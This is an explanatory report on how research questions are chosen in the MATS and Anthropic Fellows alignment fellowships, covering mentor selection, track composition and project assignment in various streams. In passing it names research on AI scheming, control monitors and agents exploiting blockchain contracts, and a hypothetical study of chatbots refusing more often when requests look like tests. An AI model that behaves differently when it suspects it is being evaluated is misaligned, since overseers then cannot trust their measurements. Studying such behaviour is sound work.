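# Who chooses the research questions in lab-mentored AI alignment fellowships

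## The two programmes and the decisions that make up a research question

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to find out when they do not. Many newcomers enter the field through a fellowship, which funds them to work full-time for some months on one project, supervised by an established researcher called a mentor. Many mentors work for frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, chiefly Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The labs' staff therefore influence what several hundred early-career researchers study, and how much they influence it depends on who chooses the research questions. The two programmes that matter most here are MATS, an independent non-profit fellowship that draws its mentors from the labs and many other places, and the Anthropic Fellows Program, which belongs to Anthropic.

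### MATS

MATS (Machine Alignment Transparency and Security) has trained researchers since late 2021. It divides its work into broad tracks, such as empirical research, theory or biosecurity, and divides each track into streams. A stream consists of one or more mentors and their fellows, who share a research agenda. A stream is lab-led if its mentors work for a frontier lab.

MATS planned its largest cohort so far for summer 2026, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. A year earlier, the summer cohort had 98 fellows and 57 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*. The number of mentors has grown much faster than the number of fellows, but several mentors may share a project, so the ratio does not show how much attention each fellow gets. MATS is also moving to three cohorts a year, as it announced when it opened applications for its first autumn round, which began on 28 September 2026.

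The running total is uncertain because MATS has published different counts. In its call for summer 2026 applications, MATS counted 446 fellows over four years. Within a month, in a longer post for the same applicants, MATS (2026) reported over 500 researchers. An archived copy of its home page from later in the year, *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, gives the total as over 527. The counts may include different groups of people, but MATS does not explain the gap.

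The main phase of MATS lasts 10 to 12 weeks, and about 75% of fellows then continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS estimates that the extension makes up roughly 60% of all the time fellows spend in the programme, and it expects them to work with high autonomy by then. So a fellow usually settles on a project in the first weeks, while working closely with a mentor, and does much of the work later, with more freedom to change the question.

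Very little of MATS's money comes from AI companies. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists about $20.9 million in cash donations for 2025, of which about $20.0 million came from two philanthropic funders, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures. The companies appear only as donors of computing credits and access to tools: Anthropic with credits worth an estimated $35,000 in 2024, Google with $100,000 in 2025, OpenAI with $120,000 in 2026, and Thinking Machines with research grants that MATS does not value. The labs mainly contribute their researchers' time, which the list of donations does not record. MATS also has a tie to its main funder beyond money, because one of its mentors works there. The *Jake Mendel* page in MATS's mentor directory gives his job as programme officer for technical AI safety at Coefficient Giving.

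Lab researchers apply to become MATS mentors, as other researchers do, and MATS selects among them. Prospective fellows then apply to the streams that interest them. Under the current rules, set out for the winter 2027 round, mentors rank applicants, applicants rank streams, and a matching process turns the two sets of rankings into offers.

### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic funds its own programme, and its staff serve as mentors. The programme began as a pilot, for which Anthropic sought 10 to 15 fellows to work for six months from March 2025. The idea grew out of about a dozen projects that Anthropic's researchers had completed with external collaborators in the year before the launch. The company concluded that backing such people could speed up progress towards its own safety priorities. Fellows are not Anthropic employees. Constellation, an organisation that runs a shared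 research workspace in Berkeley, handles applications and interviews.

The programme is now many times larger than the pilot. Anthropic reports more than 200 fellows since early 2025 and has cut the term to four months. It says fellows work on some of its "highest priority AI safety research questions"; MATS's general description of itself has no equivalent phrase. MATS asks applicants to choose among agendas that belong to many different people and organisations, whereas Anthropic invites them to work on its own agendas.

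The two programmes overlap in both people and projects. Nina Panickssery was a MATS fellow in 2023, joined Anthropic as a research scientist and later mentored MATS cohorts. Anthropic also named her as a potential mentor for its own fellows in a job description for the 2026 cohorts. One project measured how much money AI agents could steal by exploiting flaws in blockchain contracts. MATS's home page lists it as a joint MATS and Anthropic Fellows project, while Anthropic presents it as the work of its fellows. Adding the two programmes' totals together will count some people twice.

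### Four decisions

Choosing a research question involves at least four decisions: the research area, the question within that area, the method, and when to stop or publish. A hypothetical project shows how these decisions can be made separately.

Suppose that Rosa, a fellow, spends twelve weeks under Tom, who works for a lab. The area is evaluation, which means testing AI models for dangerous behaviour. The question is whether chatbots refuse harmful requests more often when the requests look like part of a test. Someone writes 200 harmful requests in two versions, one that looks like a test and one that reads like an ordinary message, then sends both to three chatbots and counts the refusals. By week nine, one chatbot refuses 4 percentage points more often in the test version, and the other two show no difference. Someone then has to decide whether to publish the result as a paper or a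 blog post, write 2,000 more requests, or drop the project.

Tom might make nearly all of these decisions. His team works on evaluation, so he hands Rosa the question, she designs the requests, and he judges the result too weak to publish. Or Rosa might arrive with her own question. Tom agrees to supervise it if she uses his team's tools for looking inside a model instead of counting refusals, and in week nine she decides to write up the small effect anyway. Rosa will probably be first author of any paper that comes out of either version, so a reader could not tell from the author order who decided what.

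The decisions also affect one another. If Rosa can afford to test only small, freely available chatbots, a question about the most capable models becomes a question about small ones without anyone deciding to change it. Similarly, at the last decision, about publication, a mentor who never assigned a topic but encourages the publication of only some results still shapes which questions the published record contains.

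Some mentors state how they will divide these decisions with fellows. In MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the programme's list of streams for that cohort, the mentors of a stream on defensive cybersecurity benchmarks say they will assign the project direction and leave fellows "significant tactical freedom". These mentors choose the area and at least the outline of the question, and leave much of the method to the fellow. A biosecurity mentor in the same cohort offers fellows wide latitude to choose a project, subject to his agreement. When a mentor can veto proposals, both mentor and fellow have some control over the question, even if every idea comes from the fellow.

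The programmes mostly set expectations about when to stop a project and whether to publish it. MATS has traditionally asked for a research plan midway and a presentation at the end. It admits fellows to the extension based on their mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of their milestones. Anthropic wants a public output, such as a paper, from the outset. Neither organisation specifies in its calls for applications who may hold back a finished paper.

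### Three origins of a project

When people ask who chose a project, they usually mean the second of Rosa's decisions, the question itself. The question can originate in three ways. In an assigned project, the mentor fixes the question before the fellow has a say. In a project from a mentor's list, one or more mentors offer several questions and the fellow picks or ranks them. In a fellow-proposed project, the fellow frames the question and a mentor agrees to supervise the work.

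MATS streams include all of these, as well as cases in between. Two mentors in the autumn 2026 cohort who study scheming, in which an AI system hides its aims from its developers, say they will set the high-level direction and that every project will follow a research agenda they have already published. A stream on physical defences against engineered pathogens gives fellows a short list of projects. In the summer cohort, a mentor in AI control (methods for keeping an AI system safe to use even if it is working against its users) proposed several projects by default but also let fellows pitch their own. An agent foundations stream, on the theory of when people can justifiably trust an AI system, had no list. The mentor and fellow were to discuss the state of the mentor's research and the fellow's interests, and settle on a topic by the second week.

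A version of MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* from the winter 2026 round said that applicants could apply with their own research proposals, though this route was likely to be more selective than applying under a mentor. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* for winter 2027 does not mention this route. Some streams in the winter 2027 round may still ask applicants for a longer research proposal, which lets fellows put forward their own ideas, but mentors also use it to assess the applicant.

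When a fellow picks a project from a list, the question "mentor or fellow?" has no single answer, because the mentors limit the options and the fellow chooses among them. Suppose Tom offers Rosa two projects, both on how chatbots behave under test. She picks one, but she has little more choice than if he had assigned it. If thirty researchers instead offer her sixty projects across eight areas, her pick decides far more, but she still can't pursue a question that none of them thought worth offering unless she may add it herself.

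With a one-line entry such as "something on test awareness", Rosa still has to find the actual question, while with a two-page plan she only has to carry it out. It also matters whether her ranking is binding or just one preference among several that someone else weighs, and whether she is free to rewrite the project in week three. All of these vary by degree, so it makes more sense to place a listed project somewhere between assigned and fellow-proposed than to call it one or the other.

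Some of the choosing also happens before anyone sees a list. Rosa applied to Tom's stream because she liked his agenda, and Tom ranked her highly, perhaps for that reason. If they agree on a project within a week, that is poor evidence about whose idea it was. Even a fellow who takes up a lab's favourite question may have wanted to work on it for years.

### What the evidence can prove

Four kinds of source give evidence about who chose the research questions, each useful for different things. Programme pages show what an organisation told applicants at a certain time, so they are the best evidence of the rules but weak evidence of what happened in practice. MATS says that its mentors differ in how directive they are, so a single description of the programme cannot fit every stream. The pages also go out of date. The older FAQ gives January to March dates for the coming round and, further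 down, June to August dates for the research phase. It evidently mixes text from different rounds, so it is hard to tell which cohorts the own-proposal route was open to.

Job descriptions are more reliable about a programme's terms, because applicants act on them. Anthropic stated in its job description that fellows would work on an empirical project aligned with its research priorities and that mentors would lead projects in listed areas. This shows what the company intended, but not how a particular mentor and fellow decided on a project in their first weeks.

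Papers record what the programmes produced and who signed it. If a paper includes a statement of each author's contribution, it may also name the person who conceived the project. The order of authors is a much poorer guide. The blockchain study lists two fellows, Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian, first and their mentors, Nicholas Carlini and Alwin Peng, last, but that order would be the same whichever of the four had the idea. Papers also leave out the projects that never became papers. Anthropic says that over 65% of its fellows have published work from their fellowship, so as many as a third may have published nothing from theirs. Its earlier job description gave the share who produced papers as over 80%. The difference may be because recent fellows have not finished, or because the two figures count different things.

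First-hand accounts are the most direct evidence of who chose a research question, though MATS picked the testimonials on its home page. These accounts differ even between two alumni who worked under the same mentor, Evan Hubinger, whom MATS lists as an Anthropic researcher. Johannes Treutlein, whose cohort began while Hubinger was still at the research institute MIRI, writes that the programme helped him get involved in Hubinger's projects. Jesse Hoogland joined Hubinger's stream on deceptive AI and, by MATS's account, became interested there in how AI systems develop during training. That interest led him to help organise the conferences from which a separate research agenda emerged. Two cases cannot show which outcome is typical, but they do show that knowing who the mentor was is not enough to tell who chose the question.

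The most useful evidence would be a count of how many projects were assigned by mentors, chosen by fellows from a list, or proposed by fellows, but neither MATS nor Anthropic appears to have published one. The summary of the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* gives an average rating of 8.1 out of 10 for mentorship in a cohort of 63 fellows. That rating measures satisfaction, and it could be just as high among fellows who were glad to be given a question. An unsigned analysis of a 2025 MATS alumni survey, with 123 mostly engaged and successful respondents, covers jobs, funding and publications but not who proposed the projects. The information needed for a count probably exists, since MATS has long collected a research plan from each fellow and Anthropic's mentors pitch their ideas to fellows at the start. Recording who first suggested each project would take either programme very little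 effort.

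## How MATS chooses its mentors and so the range of questions on offer

Before Rosa reads the description of Tom's stream, MATS has decided that Tom may mentor and how many fellows he can have. These decisions limit the questions fellows can choose from, because a fellow can rarely pursue one that no accepted mentor will supervise. MATS has changed how it makes these decisions at least once, and it has published the process in detail only for the winter 2024-25 cohort.

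### Selection before the advisory board

For winter 2023-24, MATS's executives themselves reviewed the prospective mentors. According to MATS's full retrospective on that cohort, they considered how much each person's research agenda would reduce catastrophic risk from AI, what trusted experts thought of it, whether it might open up a new approach, how experienced the person was, how they would otherwise spend their time, and how supporting them would affect the wider field.

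MATS considered each mentor's effect on the wider field partly because it worried about the influence its size gave it. It had about 60 fellows when it estimated that the whole field had around 500 technical researchers, so a lopsided cohort could unintentionally shift what the field worked on. MATS also aimed for a "diverse portfolio of research bets" because some agendas might fail or need complementary work to succeed, so each mentor's value depended partly on who else it had chosen. It thought it might add little for mentors who could already find new researchers through a university or an employer's hiring. Applied strictly, that reasoning would count against staff of frontier labs, but MATS doesn't say whether it ever rejected one for that reason.

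Funders had some indirect influence too. MATS chose mentors before fellows, partly because the number of fellows it could afford depended on how enthusiastic funders were about the mentors. The executives then gave out places according to where one more fellow would add the most value. An experienced mentor might get four places before a newer one got any, but a new mentor's first fellow might take priority over an experienced mentor's eighth.

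Afterwards MATS decided that the cohort had included too much mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. The subject had featured in 37% of fellows' talks. MATS planned to reduce it in favour of evaluations, control and scalable oversight (finding ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors). It also planned to add governance mentors and set up an advisory board of senior figures in AI safety.

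### The winter 2024-25 round

In the first round with outside advisers, 87 prospective mentors applied and asked for a total of 223 fellows. MATS expected to have 80 places, little more than a third of that number. Applicants described their field, their experience and the projects they might supervise, so MATS and its advisers saw possible research questions at this stage.

MATS listed about 100 candidate advisers and invited about 30, of whom 12 were available. They came from safety non-profits, frontier labs' safety teams, policy think-tanks and grantmaking organisations. Most worked in several fields. Six worked on control or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), six on interpretability, five on governance or security, and only one on agent foundations.

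Each adviser rated applicants from 1 to 10, mostly within the adviser's own field. Advisers could also state how confident they were, declare conflicts of interest, and recommend a minimum and an ideal number of fellows. All but one applicant received at least three ratings, and the median was four.

As a rule of thumb, MATS accepted everyone whose ratings averaged 7 or more. From those between 5 and 7, it picked some who would make the research more diverse, partly to offset biases it suspected among its advisers. Suppose three advisers give Tom an 8, a 7 and a 5. His average is 6.7, so whether he gets a place may depend on how many accepted mentors work on similar problems. For certain neglected areas, MATS gave special attention to specialists' ratings.

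MATS then set the number of fellows for each mentor, using the advisers' recommendations and ratings. For returning mentors, it also used ratings from past fellows and from its own research managers, the staff who support fellows' projects. It admitted one very prominent researcher after it had expected to finalise the numbers. When some mentors took fewer fellows than MATS had offered, it gave the spare places to other mentors and to people on its waiting list. The final cohort had 77 fellows, split as follows.

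| Research focus | Applied to mentor | Accepted as mentors | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 (21%) | 11 (29%) | 24 (31%) |
| Evaluations | 14 (16%) | 8 (21%) | 17 (22%) |
| Interpretability | 24 (28%) | 7 (18%) | 18 (23%) |
| Governance and strategy | 15 (17%) | 6 (16%) | 8 (10%) |
| AI agency | 15 (17%) | 6 (16%) | 10 (13%) |

The applicant counts in the table add up to 86, one short of the total. "AI agency" covers theories of how ideal agents behave and interact, including agent foundations and cooperation between AI systems.

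MATS accepted 7 of the 24 interpretability researchers who applied to be mentors, the lowest rate for any research area. The advisers' ratings may not be the main reason, since half the advisers worked on interpretability and MATS had already said it wanted less interpretability research.

Governance and agency researchers made up 35% of those who applied to mentor and 32% of those accepted, but their fellows made up only 23% of the cohort. Most of that drop came from the number of fellows per mentor, which averaged 1.3 in governance and 2.6 in interpretability. Governance mentors may have wanted fewer fellows, but MATS published only the total number requested, so it isn't possible to tell. Either way, counting mentors makes the cohort look more varied than counting fellows does.

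If advisers in one field rate more generously than those in another, a single cut-off also gives the first field more mentors, even if the applicants are equally good. MATS could correct for this through its discretion over applicants rated between 5 and 7, but it hasn't said how many mentors it accepted that way.

### The advisers and the later rounds

MATS describes the system as a "chain of trust" in which it selects the advisers, the advisers select mentors, the mentors select fellows, and the fellows often select the specific projects. MATS oversees every stage. It also sets the cut-offs and makes the exceptions, so the advisers inform its decisions more than they make them.

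One reader of MATS's account objected that outsiders could not check the chain without knowing who the advisers were, and could learn very little from statistics such as how many had worked at a lab. MATS replied that it had promised the advisers anonymity so that they could be candid, much as academic journals do with reviewers. The reader answered that anonymous review was a fairly recent invention with a poor record, and suggested letting advisers choose to be public. MATS later named ten of the 12 advisers; the other two had asked not to be named.

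At least two of the ten advisers work for frontier labs, Ethan Perez at Anthropic and Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind, and both also mentor for MATS. MATS disregarded any rating that advisers gave themselves, but advisers from labs and non-profits alike could still favour people who share their view of which problems matter.

For summer 2025, MATS said it would use nearly the same process. The ten named advisers stayed on and five more joined, including Jesse Clifton and Caspar Oesterheld, who work on cooperation between AI systems, a subject with only two advisers in the first round. MATS reported that 115 people applied to mentor that summer, about twice the 57 in the cohort. It has since opened mentor applications for its 2027 cohorts. It does not appear to have published the advisers, cut-offs or split by field for any cohort after summer 2025, so the winter 2024-25 rules may no longer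 apply.

### How many mentors work for frontier labs

MATS does not appear to publish the share of its mentors who work at frontier labs, and its listings support only a minimum. Here, a mentor counts as lab staff only if MATS's page for the stream names a frontier lab as the mentor's employer. The MATS page *Anthropic*, in a copy dated 17 November 2026, lists 11 such mentors, all from Anthropic, for the Anthropic stream in what appears to be the autumn 2026 cohort. MATS has not given a total for that autumn, but 11 would be 11% of the 100 mentors it planned for the summer.

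The true share is almost certainly higher, because some lab researchers run their own streams. MATS's *Arthur Conmy*, the page for one of these streams, lists Conmy's employer as Anthropic, but he isn't among the 11. Nanda also has a separate stream and had worked with about 60 MATS fellows by the time of MATS's *Summer 2026*. MATS more recently counted 631 alumni, so this one Google DeepMind researcher has mentored roughly a tenth of them.

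Figures that MATS staff gave in 2024 allow a fuller estimate for an older cohort, the winter 2023-24 fellows. Mentors rated the fellows' commitment to reducing AI risk and placed 85% of them in the upper group. In that group 27% had a lab mentor, compared with 63% in the lower group, which implies that about 32% of the rated fellows worked under someone at a frontier lab. The programme has grown a great deal since then, so the share may now be quite different.

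The result also depends on whether one counts mentors, fellows or streams. Anthropic is only one of 56 streams in the winter 2027 listing, but a single stream can contain eleven mentors. Counting fellows would best measure influence, but MATS does not publish how many each current stream has.

A mentor's employer does not always indicate their research agenda. David Peinador Veiga, who leads a biosecurity stream, would not count as lab staff because he works for Lila Sciences, which is not a frontier lab. But according to his biography in MATS's mentor directory, biosafety evaluations he developed in an earlier job appeared in the safety documents for Anthropic and Meta models.

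### Seven tracks

MATS now groups its streams into seven tracks, two of which, "Biosecurity" and "Founding and Field-Building", it introduced in autumn 2026. The table counts the winter 2027 streams listed in a copy of MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* dated 22 November 2026. The 56 streams make 74 entries because a stream can belong to several tracks.

| Track | Subject | Streams | Also in Empirical |
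|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Machine-learning experiments on the safety of AI models | 34 | – |
| Policy and Governance | How institutions govern advanced AI, and how they should | 11 | 0 |
| Biosecurity | Catastrophic biological risk, including risk from AI | 9 | 7 |
| Founding and Field-Building | Starting new AI safety organisations and programmes | 6 | 1 |
| Theory | Mathematical and philosophical foundations | 6 | 4 |
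| Strategy and Forecasting | How AI development may unfold | 4 | 0 |
| Systems Security | Protecting the hardware and software that run AI | 4 | 1 |

About 61% of the streams are therefore at least partly empirical. The two new tracks have 15 streams between them, but eight of these are also listed under Empirical, and only five are in no other track.

The Biosecurity track adds new questions even though it overlaps with the Empirical track. MATS defines the Empirical track by its methods, so a stream that tests whether AI models can help design a pathogen belongs in both. The Biosecurity track widens the range of subjects more than the range of methods. The stream furthest from the labs' usual methods is on physical defences, where fellows might study protective equipment or shelters without running any experiments on AI models. Its mentors, Aman Patel and Adin Richards, set the options,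 and both work for Coefficient Giving, one of MATS's two main funders.

The Founding and Field-Building track itself adds few research questions. Its fellows aim to launch organisations, which may later take on questions that nobody is studying now.

The number of streams is a poor guide to how many fellows each track gets. The best available evidence comes from summer 2026, before the two new tracks existed. *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis that does not appear on MATS's own website, counts 126 offers from 2,203 applications. Of these, 107 went to people who had selected the Empirical track, though many had selected other tracks as well, so some may have joined streams elsewhere. Only 19 offers went to people who had not selected Empirical. About 3.7% of those applicants got an offer, compared with 6.4% of those who had selected it. MATS still calls Empirical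 its largest track, and a count of fellows by track for the 2027 cohorts would be needed to show whether the new tracks have changed the balance.

A large Empirical track can still contain a wide range of questions. The mentors of one stream want to make AI models better at tasks that are hard to verify, such as reasoning about how to organise society. They chose the subject because they expect AI companies' usual training to neglect it. In another stream, researchers let AI agents pursue real-world goals over long periods and study what the agents do.

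### Do fellows' interests reflect the mentor pool?

When MATS surveyed its winter 2023-24 fellows about possible employers, the three most popular were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. MATS staff explained that most of the cohort were working on agendas for which these labs had leading teams. A critic who worked in AI policy replied that the cohort's interests partly reflected MATS's own choice of mentors and fellows. The critic thought MATS gave too much weight to interpretability and too little to governance, and pointed out that ERA, another fellowship, was devoting two-thirds of its places to governance.

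MATS staff answered that they had tried to find governance mentors but few were available. They approached seven for summer 2023, and only one was interested. They tried again for winter 2023-24, with little success. Before the summer 2024 and winter 2024-25 cohorts, they contacted 25, and seven more governance researchers expressed interest. The staff thought that other fellowships were already using many of the available mentors, and that some governance researchers might not want to be associated with the alignment community. MATS had at least four governance mentors in summer 2024.

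This defence was reasonable at the time, but the next round weakened it. In winter 2024-25, MATS accepted six of the 15 governance and strategy researchers who applied to mentor, and those six had eight fellows between them. Some of those it rejected may have had poor ratings, and places were short in every field, but a lack of willing mentors no longer explains the small share. The 11 streams under Policy and Governance for winter 2027 suggest that MATS has since done more of what the critic wanted.

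Applicants' preferences matter too. In summer 2026, 76% of applicants selected the Empirical track before MATS or any mentor had assessed them, so selection can't have created all of the interest in empirical work. But earlier choices of mentors have already shaped the applicant pool, because people decide whether to apply partly by looking at the mentors on offer, and someone who wants to study a subject that MATS doesn't cover will probably apply elsewhere.

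The scoring of applicants probably reinforces this. According to the same unsigned analysis, the summer 2026 round gave each empirical applicant a combined score, half of it for research skills. The research score counted in full if the applicant's experience closely matched the streams, but was multiplied by 0.85 for a related background and by 0.6 for a distant one. An applicant who earned 8 out of 10 for research skills would therefore get 4 points towards the total with a matching background, but only 2.4 with a distant one. This helps mentors find people who can start quickly, but it also favours applicants who already work on the kinds of questions the mentors study.

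MATS has tried to broaden fellows' thinking once they arrive. Before its summer 2023 cohort, MATS said it taught fellows to review the literature, notice gaps, and work backwards from a specific threat to a research question. It also wanted the field to pursue as many lines of research in parallel as was prudent. This training may well help a fellow spot a neglected question, but by then the fellow already has a mentor and has to find one willing to supervise that question.

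## How projects are proposed and assigned in MATS streams led by lab staff

A fellow who joins a MATS stream has one or more mentors but usually doesn't have a project yet. MATS tells applicants that fellows typically scope their projects with their mentors in the early weeks. In several lab-led streams, however, the mentors write the projects before the fellows arrive, and the fellows mainly rank those projects.

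Most streams publish a short statement of how they select projects, and older versions of these statements show where mentors have changed their rules. Neither MATS nor the labs appear to have published the results of project selection in any lab-led stream, such as how many fellows got their first choice.

### The Anthropic stream

Anthropic opens the programme with a session where researchers pitch projects to the fellows. MATS then gives fellows about a week to try the projects that interest them and to "derisk" them, which means finding out early whether something will stop a project from working. The fellows submit their preferences at the end of that week, and each has an assigned project from week two. Whoever pitched the project becomes the primary mentor and has the main say on its key decisions. Other mentors can join as co-mentors.

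The trial week gives fellows a real say, because they can judge a project by working on it. Rosa might discover that a pitch she liked depends on data nobody has, or that a dull-sounding project gives an odd result on the second day. But if each of the 11 mentors listed for the stream pitched two projects, and Rosa spent a full day on each one she tried, she would get through only five of the 22 in the week. She would have to rank the rest by their pitches and what she already knew about the mentors.

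Fellows may also pitch their own projects. MATS sets no conditions, such as a required subject or previous research experience, but it doesn't explain what happens after a fellow pitches. A researcher who pitches a project becomes the primary mentor of the fellow who chooses it. Fellows can't mentor themselves, so they have to persuade one of the researchers to take on their idea. Those researchers have limited time and have just pitched ideas of their own, so they probably already have a favourite. MATS has not published how many fellows pitch projects or how many of their ideas are taken on.

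It is also unclear who makes the assignments. MATS says the matching depends on fellows' research interests and what they want from the programme. Mentors may help decide which fellow gets which project, but MATS doesn't mention this in its published rule.

In summer 2026 the stream was a joint Anthropic and OpenAI one. MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream* sets out the same steps, except that dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research (a non-profit that works on AI control) and other safety organisations would pitch ideas. Fellows would therefore hear from many people besides the 13 official mentors, all of whom MATS lists as Anthropic staff. One mentor, Milad Nasr, had moved between the two companies, and an earlier copy of *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream* gives his employer as OpenAI.

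The later description of the Anthropic stream no longer mentions the outside researchers. If they no longer take part, fellows now choose among ideas from one company's staff and any they pitch themselves. That would greatly change who sets the options, but MATS may only have shortened the text when it renamed the stream.

Older rules show that the amount of choice has varied within Anthropic. In MATS's *AI Oversight + Control*, which dates from about 2024-25, Ethan Perez said he would have several project ideas, ask fellows to score each one for interest and fit, and match them accordingly. He wanted fellows to learn to carry out a well-defined project as a first step into research, but he might be more flexible with people who had already led two or more machine-learning projects. Jan Leike, who co-led Anthropic's alignment science team, described only one project, on making AI models as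 honest as possible without human supervision. The current invitation to pitch is, as written, more open to newcomers than Perez's earlier rule.

### Google DeepMind's shared list

Several Google DeepMind mentors select projects jointly. MATS's *Google DeepMind*, which appears to describe the autumn 2026 cohort, gives the procedure in more detail than the Anthropic stream does:

1. Close to the start of the programme, the mentors share a list of proposed projects, each with a primary mentor and sometimes a secondary one.
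2. Fellows take some time to think, read the relevant literature, question the mentors and talk to one another.
3. Each fellow fills in a form, ranking a set number of projects and naming any teammates or mentors they would prefer.
4. The mentors allocate fellows to teams and projects, aiming to satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible.

Fellows get no trial week, so they judge the projects by reading and asking questions. The mentors don't invite them to pitch projects. To give applicants an idea of what to expect, the mentors published 22 example directions, mostly on scheming, and said they had already supervised work on many of them.

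Fellows in this stream work in teams of two or three, which makes an unusual question harder to pursue. Rosa would need a mentor willing to supervise it and at least one other fellow who wanted to spend the programme on it. Projects on the list also need at least two fellows, so if only one ranks a project highly, the mentors may have to leave it undone or assign it to someone who didn't much want it. MATS does not explain what they do in that case.

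The mentors look for fellows who can think of experiments and research questions that fit the project plan. They also expect fellows to make low-level decisions on their own, so the team controls much of the method.

### Individual mentors at Google DeepMind

Two of the DeepMind mentors tell fellows not to expect to pursue their own ideas. According to MATS's *David Lindner*, Lindner's fellows work on a project from a predefined list and "should not expect to work on your own research idea". MATS's *Roland S. Zimmermann (GDM stream)* contains almost the same sentence. Lindner's fellows can still revise the projects on the list, and Zimmermann's can choose among the proposals and form teams around them. The same wording was still in MATS's published list of streams for autumn 2026.

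Mary Phuong, who works on AI control at the same company, gives her fellows more say. She offers about five projects and asks her fellows to look for weaknesses in them, fill in the details and choose one to own (MATS, *Mary Phuong*). She will also consider a fellow's own project if it sounds promising, but warns that she would be a less useful adviser on it.

That warning is fair, and it probably discourages people. New researchers come to MATS largely for a mentor's advice, so a fellow who proposes a project gives up some of the benefit of the program. An unnamed DeepMind stream in the autumn 2026 list, very likely Phuong's because it also offers about five projects, is stricter and requires fellows' proposals to be well articulated, promising and aligned with the mentor's research interests. Fellows in this stream can therefore choose their question but have little say over the research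 area.

Earlier, around 2024-25, Lindner was happy for fellows to propose projects if they had research experience, such as having successfully led a machine-learning project. He advised most others to pick from his list, because they would start the technical work sooner and typically have better results by the end. His later rule has no exception for experienced fellows. MATS gives no reason for the change, but a joint list and fixed teams would make individual exceptions harder.

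His argument for the list is good for a short programme. A fellow who spends four of twelve weeks finding a question loses a third of the time for answering it, and a mentor is more likely to know which ideas other researchers have already tried. The drawback is that fellows get less practice at choosing problems. Neel Nanda counts choosing problems among the research skills that take longest to learn, and he tests applicants for it before admitting them.

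### Neel Nanda's stream

For the winter 2026 round, Nanda asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and to write up what they had learned. He gave them a long list of problems that interested him but didn't require them to use it. He told them he would be more excited about work that matched his interests, though he also welcomed applications that surprised him with something new. Because applicants knew his preferences and were competing for few places, many probably stayed close to his list.

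About 32 applicants entered a paid, five-week online exploration phase. They prepared part-time for the first three weeks, partly by doing projects of a few days with other candidates, and then worked in pairs on a full-time research sprint for the last two. Nanda chose about eight of them for the 12-week research phase, based largely on their sprints. During this phase, each pair writes a paper and meets with him for an hour and a half a week.

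This process dates back to at least winter 2023-24, when Nanda's fellows took a month of remote training that ended in a sprint, according to MATS. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), a notice on DMANET, a mailing list for researchers in discrete mathematics and algorithms, gives the same five weeks and roughly 32 places for the summer 2026 round.

There is no public account of how the pairs choose a project for the research phase. The space for project selection is blank in MATS's *Neel Nanda*, part of the winter 2027 listing. A pair might continue its sprint project, take a problem from Nanda's list or start on something else. Nanda takes part in the decision, since he counts choosing a good problem and knowing when to abandon one among the main things he helps fellows with.

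There is some evidence that people keep working on sprint questions after the sprint. After the round before winter 2026, Nanda helped eight to ten people who had not reached the research phase write papers based on their sprint projects. Those questions became papers without going through a mentor's project list at MATS. It isn't known how many of the questions the participants came up with and how many Nanda suggested.

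Five people from that round who had not reached Nanda's research phase found other MATS mentors through the sprint. Arthur Conmy, now at Anthropic, planned to interview sprint participants whom Nanda didn't take for summer 2026. MATS describes project selection in Conmy's stream only by saying that mentors will talk through project ideas with the fellow. At least two other streams use the same sentence in the autumn 2026 list, so it is probably a stock answer on a form, and it doesn't show how much a fellow's ideas influence the choice.

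Lindner, Phuong and Nanda work for the same company but give fellows very different amounts of choice. Lindner looks for strong engineers and gives them a list of projects, while Nanda requires applicants to choose a problem before he admits them. Knowing that lab staff lead a stream is therefore not enough to predict how it selects projects.

### Streams outside the labs

Some mentors outside the labs give fellows more choice of project than lab mentors do, but several are at least as directive. MATS's *Redwood Research* lists 11 mentors, all from Redwood, who assign projects by default but are open to pitches. As described, this gives fellows less choice than the Anthropic stream, where everyone ranks the options.

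Another stream in the autumn 2026 cohort studies black-box monitors, which try to detect scheming from an AI agent's actions, without looking inside the model. According to MATS, everyone in the stream works on the same project. The mentor, whose description mentions no lab, gives fellows a lot of freedom over daily decisions and direction, and hopes that within a few weeks they will understand the project better than the mentor does. But fellows accept the research question by joining. The streams on the science of scheming and on cybersecurity benchmarks also fix the general direction.

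Mentors can also limit the choice by asking for a particular method. Interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey says in MATS's *Lee Sharkey* that he would like projects in his stream to draw on, or preferably build on, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD). He helped develop this technique, which breaks a neural network's parameters into simpler parts.

Mentors and fellows in theory streams rely more on conversation to choose projects. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit in Berkeley, tries to explain mathematically how neural networks behave. It pairs each fellow with a suitable mentor, and the two decide on a project based on ARC's research goals and the fellow's preferences. Most fellows work on several projects during their stay, so they can correct a poor first choice more easily than someone who has joined a team for twelve weeks.

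Abram Demski's agent foundations stream also settles topics by discussion, but the discussion starts from his own research. MATS's *Abram Demski* mentions only "some flexibility" about specific projects. In another theory stream, on heuristic explanations for mathematical statements, the mentor discusses a few problems with each fellow and gives them time to try each one. MATS expects those fellows to be working almost entirely on one problem by week three. This trial period resembles Anthropic's trial week, but lasts longer and doesn't end in a ranking.

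Fellows had the most freedom in the oldest case, John Wentworth's 2022 stream. Three of them, Garrett, Chu and Johannes, spent their whole first week choosing a project, including a first day on strategies for coming up with good ones. *How (not) to choose a research project*, which they wrote after three weeks, describes their decision to look for a general method of turning intuitive concepts, such as roundness, into precise definitions. They hoped the method would later work for concepts that matter in alignment, such as agency. The fellows clearly chose this question themselves, though their title suggests they thought they could have chosen better. Lindner's list is meant to reduce the risk of a poor choice.

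The table compares the stated rules. MATS doesn't date its stream pages, so the last column gives the cohort each rule appears to belong to.

| Stream | Who proposes projects | May fellows propose their own? | Who assigns projects | Cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Researchers, at a pitch session | Yes | Not stated; fellows give preferences | Autumn 2026 |
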